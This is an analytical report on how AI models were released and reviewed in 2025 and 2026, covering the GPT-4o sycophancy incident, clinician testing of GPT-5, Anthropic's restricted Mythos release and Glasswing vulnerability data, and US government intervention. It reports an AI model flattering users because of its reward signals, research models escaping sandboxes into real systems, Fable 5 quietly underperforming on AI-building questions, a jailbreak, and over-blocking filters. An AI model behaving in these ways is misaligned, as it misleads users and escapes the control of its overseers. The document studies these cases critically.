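By Sunday OpenAI knew that something had gone wrong. That night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

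### Why the favourable ratings misled OpenAI

During training, OpenAI has a model write many answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this change and others combined to weaken the main signal, which had kept flattery under control. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

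For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while two new signals each score the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weights | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main signal 80%, one new signal 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Main signal 60%, two new signals 20% each | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one only when both new signals are added, so testing each change by itself would not reveal the problem.

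The A/B test was also a poor check for this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training. If people rate flattering answers highly, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more, and will then do well in a test of whether they like the model.

Averages can also hide harm to a few vulnerable people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A test on 10,000 people would include about 15 such users in a week, too few to affect the average rating. If the share was the same in April, about 750,000 of the 500 million weekly users would have had such conversations each week.

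In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither of its accounts mentions commercial pressure. Commercial pressure is difficult to separate from an overemphasis on short-term feedback, because the ratings and usage data that favoured the launch also indicate whether a product is popular. Long-term satisfaction would be a better measure, but someone can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that encourages a delusion.

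The decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. OpenAI does not report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that later proved harmless. If testers felt uneasy before most launches, a rule to stop whenever they did would have delayed many good updates. But OpenAI had expected this update to be fairly subtle, so users would have lost little if it had taken another week to investigate.

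### New rules for approval

OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could now block a release, even when nobody could measure them precisely and the A/B test looked good. The company would add tests for sycophancy and give spot checks more influence. In some cases, volunteers would try a model before other users. It also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

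These rules would have given the testers' doubts more weight in April, but they still leave the decision to OpenAI, which set no threshold for how many testers must object or how strongly. The most convincing evidence that the rules work would be OpenAI stopping a launch because its testers disliked a model that users preferred.

Within days, public use revealed a fault that the tests had missed. OpenAI corrected it quickly, but the fix could not undo anything people had done on the model's advice. Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the incident includes an estimate of how many users were harmed.

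### Mental-health clinicians and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, before it had finished improving its tests for users in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that an update on 3 October reflected this work. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) had reported in September that over 90 physicians in 30 countries would advise on mental health and help evaluate the models. By late October, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had contributed.

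According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the clinicians wrote ideal replies, analysed and rated the models' answers, and gave general advice. OpenAI trained and scored the model using detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour. For example, it taught the model to respond kindly to a frightened person without confirming a delusion, and to encourage lonely users to spend time with other people.

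| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired answers, rated by clinicians | Fall in failures in real use, estimated by OpenAI | Share of answers that passed OpenAI's automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 39% (677 answers) | 65% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% (630 answers) | 65% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% (507 answers) | About 80% | 50% before, 97% after |

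The clinicians compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o, while the baseline in the other two columns is the August version of GPT-5. The percentages therefore cannot be compared directly. Still, all three methods showed an improvement, so one faulty measure is unlikely to account for the whole effect.

The size of the improvement is much less certain. On the automated test for psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. That is more than twice the reduction clinicians found, although they compared against a different model. A model trained to follow OpenAI's guides will probably do well when software scores it against them, even if some of its answers would not satisfy an independent psychiatrist.

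The clinicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. Two raters who each called half of the answers undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time. OpenAI does not report whether the clinicians knew which model had written an answer. If they did know, they might have favoured the version they had helped to improve.

OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its automated test, so the 8% failure rate does not apply to ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledges that relevant conversations are so rare in real use that small errors in detecting them can greatly change the estimates. It also warns that later figures may not be comparable because its methods will change.

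Most importantly, all these figures describe what the model wrote and do not show whether fewer people hurt themselves or more sought help. An outside team could improve on the ratings by choosing its own conversations and criteria and hiding the models' names. To measure harm, it would also need to follow users who had agreed to take part.

Lawsuits may eventually provide some evidence about individual cases. In an update on its mental-health work, OpenAI reported that a court had brought together a number of such cases involving ChatGPT in a single proceeding in California. The company said it would handle them with care, transparency and respect.

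### What clinicians might have found earlier

Clinicians could probably have detected the flattery before the April launch. An A/B test includes conversations with people in crisis only if such people happen to be among its users, but a psychiatrist can write as many of these conversations as reviewers need. For example, the psychiatrist could play a man who has stopped sleeping and wants to spend his savings on a sudden business idea, and see whether the model encourages him.

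Such a test could be small. Suppose clinicians put 200 of these conversations to both the old model and the new one, and found that 20% of the old model's answers and 35% of the new model's were undesired. The difference would be 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 24. The clinicians would have to read 400 answers, less than a quarter of the number that OpenAI's experts later reviewed for GPT-5. These percentages are invented, but a change obvious enough for the public to notice in a weekend would probably have produced a clear difference in the test.

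OpenAI also had some access to specialists at the time. In a later statement about sensitive conversations, it mentioned working with mental-health and safety experts for more than two years, which must have begun before April 2025. But by its own account, its model designers did the spot checks. They noticed that something was wrong, and a clinician might have explained why it mattered.

One clear advantage of working after release was that OpenAI could learn from real conversations. It admitted that it had not made personal advice a primary focus, because people had used ChatGPT less for this a year earlier. Clinicians who joined before the launch might have made the same mistake and concentrated on explicit questions about suicide. They would also have had trouble predicting how people become attached to a chatbot over many months.

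In the seven weeks between the August version of GPT-5 and the October update, people in distress used a model that OpenAI would soon improve substantially. Delaying GPT-5 would not necessarily have protected them, because many would have continued to use GPT-4o. The clinicians rated GPT-4o worse than the October model, but the published results do not compare GPT-4o with the August one. OpenAI might have done better to release GPT-5 for other purposes and direct sensitive conversations to whichever model handled them best. In September, it began directing some of them to a more careful version of GPT-5.

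The later work can still prevent harm from future models. OpenAI has added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests it runs before release, so its reviews of new models now draw on what clinicians learned about an earlier model in use.

### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI tightened its release process again in 2026, after a research model escaped its isolated environment in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers. Reviewers must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model can move to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, describes the process in detail.

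| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Evidence before this stage | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems | Tests of whether models can escape the isolation, repeated during the stage | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees in their ordinary work, with access to the internet and company code | Tests of whether the model evades restrictions and whether staff can monitor it | The model's own behaviour, filters and monitoring |
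| Release | People and organisations outside OpenAI | Further safety tests, plus a review of warnings from staff use; outside tests for the most capable models | The model's own behaviour, filters and investigations of misuse |

Before its employees use a new model, OpenAI replays records of earlier programming work to see how the model would behave. This is somewhat like a hospital's silent trial, and employee use then serves as a pilot. But employees mostly use the model for their jobs, so this pilot is unlikely to show how it would respond to a lonely teenager or someone with psychosis.

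The rules deal mainly with cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape human control, and add little on schools, jobs or trust in institutions. The 2025 behaviour rules and the new mental-health tests are more relevant to faults like the one in GPT-4o.

OpenAI can stop training a model or decide not to release it if the evidence falls short of the company's standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes how the company would like to turn this evidence into safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, and OpenAI aspires to equally rigorous ones for AI.

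### The independence of OpenAI's reviewers

OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group for its most capable models. Under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe risks, the group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice. A Safety and Security Committee of the board oversees these decisions. Both bodies remain in the November 2026 process, but the committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company.

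The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring. On other occasions, the committee asked for more information before its final review. This is better evidence that the committee works as a check on releases than a count of its reviews, because it concerns the timing of particular releases. To judge whether the delays reduced harm, one would also need to know what worried the committee and what OpenAI changed in the meantime.

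Reviewers inside a company also depend on it for their staff and budget. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded in July its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

In November OpenAI began to bring in outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and its models' alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend). The protocols for these assessments cover conflicts of interest, disputes, discussions with employees and publication. The assessors could notice risks that OpenAI's staff have overlooked or have reason to play down, but they specialise in AI systems rather than medicine or teaching. OpenAI could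 similarly let clinicians design their own tests of ChatGPT before a launch and publish the results.

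## Claude Mythos Preview: release to critical-infrastructure defenders first

OpenAI's stages limit who can use a new model until reviewers accept the evidence for the next step. Anthropic had set a stricter limit on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix security flaws before attackers had equally good tools.

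Anthropic first gave the strongest version of its model to selected users, through hosted services that let it revoke their access, and released a restricted version to the public nine weeks later. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 began by giving the public the weakest version.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker misuse software, for example to steal data or shut down a hospital's computers. A patch is a change that removes the flaw. Finding serious vulnerabilities used to take rare expertise, so many went unnoticed for years. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but it was good enough at programming to find them largely by itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had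 survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

The model could also work out how to exploit many of these flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. These results measure capability, the first of Weidinger and colleagues' three layers. Anthropic had to infer the effects on society, and warned that attacks could become much more frequent and destructive.

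The same skills help defenders and attackers, and Anthropic knew of no safeguards that could reliably stop attackers while still serving defenders, so it relied on controlling who used the model. It expected the defenders' advantage to be temporary. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2 June 2026) predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within six to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards.

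### The partners and their terms

Anthropic named 11 launch partners: the bank JPMorganChase, the nonprofit Linux Foundation, and the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. It also admitted over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Partners could search their own code and open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse. They could also test finished programs without seeing the source code, and simulate attacks to find weaknesses in their defences. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic asked partners to share what they learned where they could. It also promised a public report within 90 days, and published one after 45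 days.

Power, water and healthcare organisations were poorly represented in the first group of partners. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, partly to fill this gap. It chose organisations whose software an attacker could use to cause a catastrophe, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it received access. These requirements matter because anyone who broke into a partner's account could use the model too.

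Outsiders cannot easily check how Anthropic applied its test. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* notes that the company identified neither the new partners nor their countries. Other reports named some of them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had gained access. Hale's *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the telecoms company BT was the first UK firm to join publicly.

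### A public version after nine weeks

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5 went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* explains that both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has filters that detect risky requests and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The filters cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers.

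In Anthropic's early data, at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions never needed the weaker model, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Nolan that the filters might initially block some harmless requests.

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release, yet it released Fable 5 a week later. One possible explanation is that Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but settled for strong ones. Fable 5's filters block a great deal of legitimate security work along with the attacks, so on this reading Anthropic released the model without solving the hardest part of the problem, which was making the safeguards precise.

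Penn said the company had become more confident in its safeguards, which its own staff and outside testers had tried to defeat. Nolan notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier. There is no evidence that the filing affected the decision. But in its posts in April, May and early June, Anthropic had not set a test score that the safeguards must reach. A published threshold would have let outsiders judge whether the safeguards had improved enough or Anthropic had relaxed its standard.

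### Access from August to December 2026

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | The public | Fable 5, with filters |
| 9 June | Existing partners | Mythos 5 |
| 21 August | Business customers on Claude Enterprise plans | The results of Mythos 5 scans |
| 6 October | Security teams and individuals that pass vetting | Three levels of access, including Mythos 5.1 |

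The US government at one point ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls.

The August step gave customers the model's results without access to the model itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argued that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product can have Mythos 5 scan code they own, and they receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes. A person must approve each fix. This arrangement can reach far more defenders than direct access, but limits them to the tasks Anthropic has built into the product.

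In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had relaxed the filters on weaker models for vetted professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of trusted access. Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems whose owners have authorised them. Existing Glasswing partners moved to Specialized Access, which has the fewest safeguards.

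*Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards on 50 cybersecurity tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary users and 46 for users with Defense Access. They blocked none for users with Red Team Access, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. Anthropic therefore depends on choosing trustworthy users for Red Team Access and monitoring what they do.

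LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the program gives specialists fewer filters in return for closer monitoring. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), adds that participants must let Anthropic retain their data. Individual researchers can apply for Defense Access, but only organisations can apply for Red Team Access. Defense Access users have until 15 December to adopt a login method that resists phishing.

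On 10 November, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the release of another version. The October programme also covers new models, and Anthropic's *Security* page listed no later change to the three levels as of early December.

### From 6,202 suspected flaws to 75 patches

Besides serving its partners, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. Companies and governments depend on this software, but volunteers often maintain it. Its 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the results for flaws the model had rated high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of these by then. Six outside security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic did the rest.

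| Stage | 22 May, high or critical flaws | 2 November, all severities |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | – |
| Reported to maintainers | About 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |

In May, 91% of the checked flaws were real and 62% were as serious as the model had suggested. Maintainers had patched 14% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. The last two rows include reports that nobody had checked, because some maintainers had asked for them, so these rows are not strictly a subset of the ones above. The unchecked reports count as high or critical based only on the model's rating.

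Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Anthropic also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. It said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. If that average includes only completed patches, it leaves out the slowest cases.

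The November column comes from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of open-source findings. It includes less serious flaws and flaws found by other Claude models, so its 629 patches cannot be compared with the 75 in May. The dashboard's May figures for all severities were 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches. The share of reported flaws patched doubled from 6% in May to 12% in November.

The backlog grew much faster than the number of patches. Over those 164 days, maintainers patched 532 more flaws, or about 3.2 a day, while Anthropic reported about 21 a day. The number reported but not patched rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. At 3.2 a day, clearing it would take almost four years even if Anthropic sent no more reports. That estimate is too high, since some of the reports are wrong and maintainers will reasonably decide not to fix others.

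### Why patching limits the head start

Suppose that maintainers can patch *μ* flaws a day, that defenders have a head start of *T* days, and that the model finds *F* flaws. The number patched before attackers catch up is at most:

min(*F*, *μT*)

With *μ* at 3.2 and a head start of 180 days, maintainers could patch about 580 flaws, whether the model finds 5,000 or 38,000. A better model can still help by identifying the most dangerous flaws, so that maintainers fix those first, or by writing patches they can trust. The Hacker News cautions that AI-written patches can introduce new security problems.

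A patch also protects nobody until people install it. Publishing one can help attackers, because it shows them the flaw. Axios reports that in one test Mythos took 31 minutes to turn an already public Windows flaw into a working exploit. A hospital that waits a month to update its computers would be exposed for almost all of that time.

Companies that own their code tend to patch it faster than open-source maintainers do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities using Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Open-source maintainers had patched fewer than a third as many from Anthropic's reports by November, although the customers' vulnerabilities may have been easier to fix. For many defenders, staff who can change the code may matter more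 than access to the strongest model.

The partners' own totals are far larger. The Hacker News reports that the partners surveyed found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Open-source scanning found another 5,500, and more than 33,000 of the combined total were of high or critical severity. Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher because many partners are missing from the survey. The figures do not show how many of these vulnerabilities the partners fixed.

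### Disputes over the figures

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, has tracked Glasswing since April and is much less impressed. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 fixed flaws in the ledger that accompanies Anthropic's dashboard, compared with 629 on the dashboard itself. Timing may explain part of the gap, because the ledger includes a flaw's details only after its disclosure period ends.

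Garrity also criticises the 1,654 findings that Anthropic had marked as duplicates, which he takes as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so these entries mostly show untidy record-keeping.

His doubts about accuracy are better founded. Anthropic's 94% success rate in November covers flaws that security firms had checked, and it counts as successes real bugs that maintainers would never fix. By then Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by 6 November,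 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. This is one project, but it shows how different the results can look to a maintainer.

The model also tends to overstate severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% of the same flaws that way. Maintainers may sometimes underrate flaws in their own software, but a gap this wide means the model's unchecked counts, such as the 6,202 in May, are poor estimates of the danger.

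### Did the restriction prevent attacks?

Anthropic made two decisions in April, and each needs to be compared with what would have happened without it. It kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, which could have prevented attacks by people who would otherwise have used the model, and it gave the model to defenders, which could have prevented attacks through the flaws they fixed.

The value of keeping the model from the public depends partly on how soon attackers could get something similar. Anthropic's forecast of six to 12 months puts this between December 2026 and June 2027. At least one competitor was not far behind, since the OpenAI research model broke into Hugging Face in July, three months after Glasswing began. The break-in does not prove that the model equalled Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had not released it, but it suggests that Anthropic had little time in which it alone could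 help defenders.

Firefox provides some of the best evidence that Mythos Preview found flaws defenders would otherwise have missed. Using Mythos Preview, Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in one version of the browser as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions contained different code and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

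In other cases Glasswing added nothing. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws listed in the ledger before Anthropic told them. An earlier VulnCheck post mentions that the security company AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts internet traffic, well before Anthropic reported it.

There is little evidence on actual attacks. VulnCheck identified 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic's work had uncovered, and attackers had exploited two of them. Defenders may have patched the others in time, attackers may have had easier targets, or the flaws may never have been very useful to attackers. The count excludes the thousands of flaws that remain secret and unpatched, which a new attacker with a similar model could find.

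On 8 October, six months after the launch, Anthropic (2026) introduced its Cyber Mission, a long-term programme to support defenders, and wrote that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

Anthropic could have used the June expansion to compare how many serious flaws were fixed over eight weeks by organisations that joined in April and by similar ones that were still waiting. The comparison would have been much stronger if Anthropic had chosen some of the first partners by lot from equally suitable applicants. Eight weeks would still have been too short to detect a change in successful attacks, which are rare at any one organisation.

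### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI also vets users of its most capable cybersecurity models. According to Axios, it gives unrestricted access only to approved security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, while other customers get a restricted version. By June the two companies had reached much the same arrangement, though Anthropic had begun with organisations responsible for important code, while OpenAI was already vetting individual researchers as well as organisations.

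OpenAI's approach can admit independent experts who find flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's initial approach was better suited to fixing flaws, because many of its partners could change the code themselves. Anthropic's Defense Access has since admitted individuals, which narrows the difference.

### A company that chooses the defenders

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Early access could give CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, a commercial advantage over smaller rivals that had to wait.

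Anthropic can reply that somebody had to choose quickly, and that the number of people an attack could harm is a sensible criterion. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work. In October it opened applications to any qualifying security team, but it still decides who qualifies. An independent body could publish the criteria, the number of refusals and a way to appeal without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

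Small defenders also complain that too few organisations have access. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations had access after the June expansion. According to the Korean summary, Mythos 5.1 was open only to certain vetted organisations in the United States before October.

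Still, a small defender can benefit without using the model. When maintainers fix a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, every school or clinic that installs the update is safer. A water company that relies on old, specialised equipment and has nobody to update it benefits much less. Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, launched in October, sends engineers to the defenders of such equipment, which helps them more directly than access to a model would.

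### The burden on volunteers

Glasswing has moved some of the work of checking suspected flaws from Anthropic to maintainers. Poireault reports that Anthropic had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws by October, and said it was "bottlenecked" by the number of people available to check them. It then launched OSS Scanner, a free service through which maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. Anthropic also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for all of them.

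In Anthropic's defence, these maintainers chose to take part, and some would rather see a doubtful report now than a confirmed one in six months. An attacker with a similar model would not wait for them to catch up. Three security organisations concluded in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" as attackers used AI to find flaws faster than anyone could patch them.

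The funding did not match the bottleneck very well. In April, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. Its $35 million fund in August was also in credits. Credits can pay for scans and draft patches, but an unpaid maintainer with 45 reports to read needs time. Anthropic could instead have paid more people to check and repair the code.

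In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) also objected in June that the company had released too few details for outsiders to judge its claims. Publishing unpatched flaws would have helped attackers, so Anthropic instead publishes a code derived from each report. Once the report is public, anyone can use the code to check that Anthropic has not rewritten it. This works well for individual open-source flaws, but outsiders cannot use it to check the partners' figure of 129,000.

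### The effects the gate did not cover

Anthropic made public release depend on safeguards against misuse. Security specialists took part as partners, testers and reviewers of reported flaws. They were sensible domain stakeholders to involve for this risk, but they could say much less about how a more capable general-purpose model would affect employment or education.

Employment was an obvious subject to examine. Penn told Nolan that there were "some use cases where it's a replacement" for knowledge work, though she also thought the model would expand what people could do. None of the conditions Anthropic set in April, May or June concerned the workers the model might replace. Through its Economic Index, Anthropic studies how people use Claude in their jobs, but only after release, when the findings can no longer affect who gets the model first.

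Fable 5 initially gave deliberately weaker answers to questions about building advanced AI without telling users, which drew immediate criticism. *Behold Mythos!*, from the AI newsletter *The Batch*, quotes Dean Ball, an AI researcher and policy analyst, calling the practice "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed the system so that it either refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and tells the user in both cases.

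The newsletter's editors still object that Anthropic is restricting work that might compete with its own. A few outside AI researchers could have raised both complaints before the launch. The repair after release was fast, and any harm was probably small, but users could not tell which of their earlier answers the system had weakened.

Restricting access also did little to reduce risks inside Anthropic. On 30 July the company disclosed three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems. Vetting outside users could not have prevented these incidents, because Anthropic was running the tests itself.

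## GPT-5.6: a limited release at the US government's request

In April 2026, Anthropic decided on its own who could use Claude Mythos Preview. By June, the US government was intervening in such decisions. President Trump created a voluntary scheme for officials to examine powerful models early. His administration also barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group before releasing it to the public.

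| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 12 June | Export controls lead Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 3 August | The White House announces that its testing framework is ready |
| 25 September | News emerges that the US wants to review new models before British testers do |
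| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the US has dropped this request |

### The executive order

The official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with three parts:

1. Security agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed it. These are "covered frontier models".
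2. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Their early access is meant to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Developers can decline to take part. The order bars the use of this process to create a compulsory licence for new models, and it creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court. The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public might wait much longer.

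An earlier outline had given the government 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued the longer period would slow product releases. Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details, so the framework did not yet exist when the government intervened in the June releases.

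### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on that model and Mythos 5, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The department's directive covered foreign nationals living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they now need a way to check their users' nationality.

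In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no specific reason. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. It argued that every model is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

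This is only one side of the dispute, and officials may have had evidence they did not share with the company. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned the authorities about jailbreaks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. By 26 June the government had allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos for selected organisations.

### How OpenAI's partners were cleared

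Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

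Two days later, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI announced a limited preview of three models: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra and the cheapest, Luna. Bloomberg reported 20 partners, according to The Stack.

Accounts differ on how much power the government had over the list. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. But in a memo to staff, quoted in Park's *The Federal Gate*, Altman said the government would be "approving access customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the company sent names and the government gave feedback.

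The partners' names are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials rejected anyone or whether a hospital or school was among those admitted. In its July launch announcement, OpenAI quoted praise from early customers such as Cursor and Lovable, which both make programming tools, but did not identify them as being among these partners.

OpenAI accepted the restriction as the best route to a wider release within weeks, and presented its cooperation as voluntary. It opposed making such a process permanent, arguing that the process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". Refusing could have looked risky after what had just happened to Anthropic, but Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. That episode is therefore unlikely to fully explain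 OpenAI's cooperation.

### What the testers found

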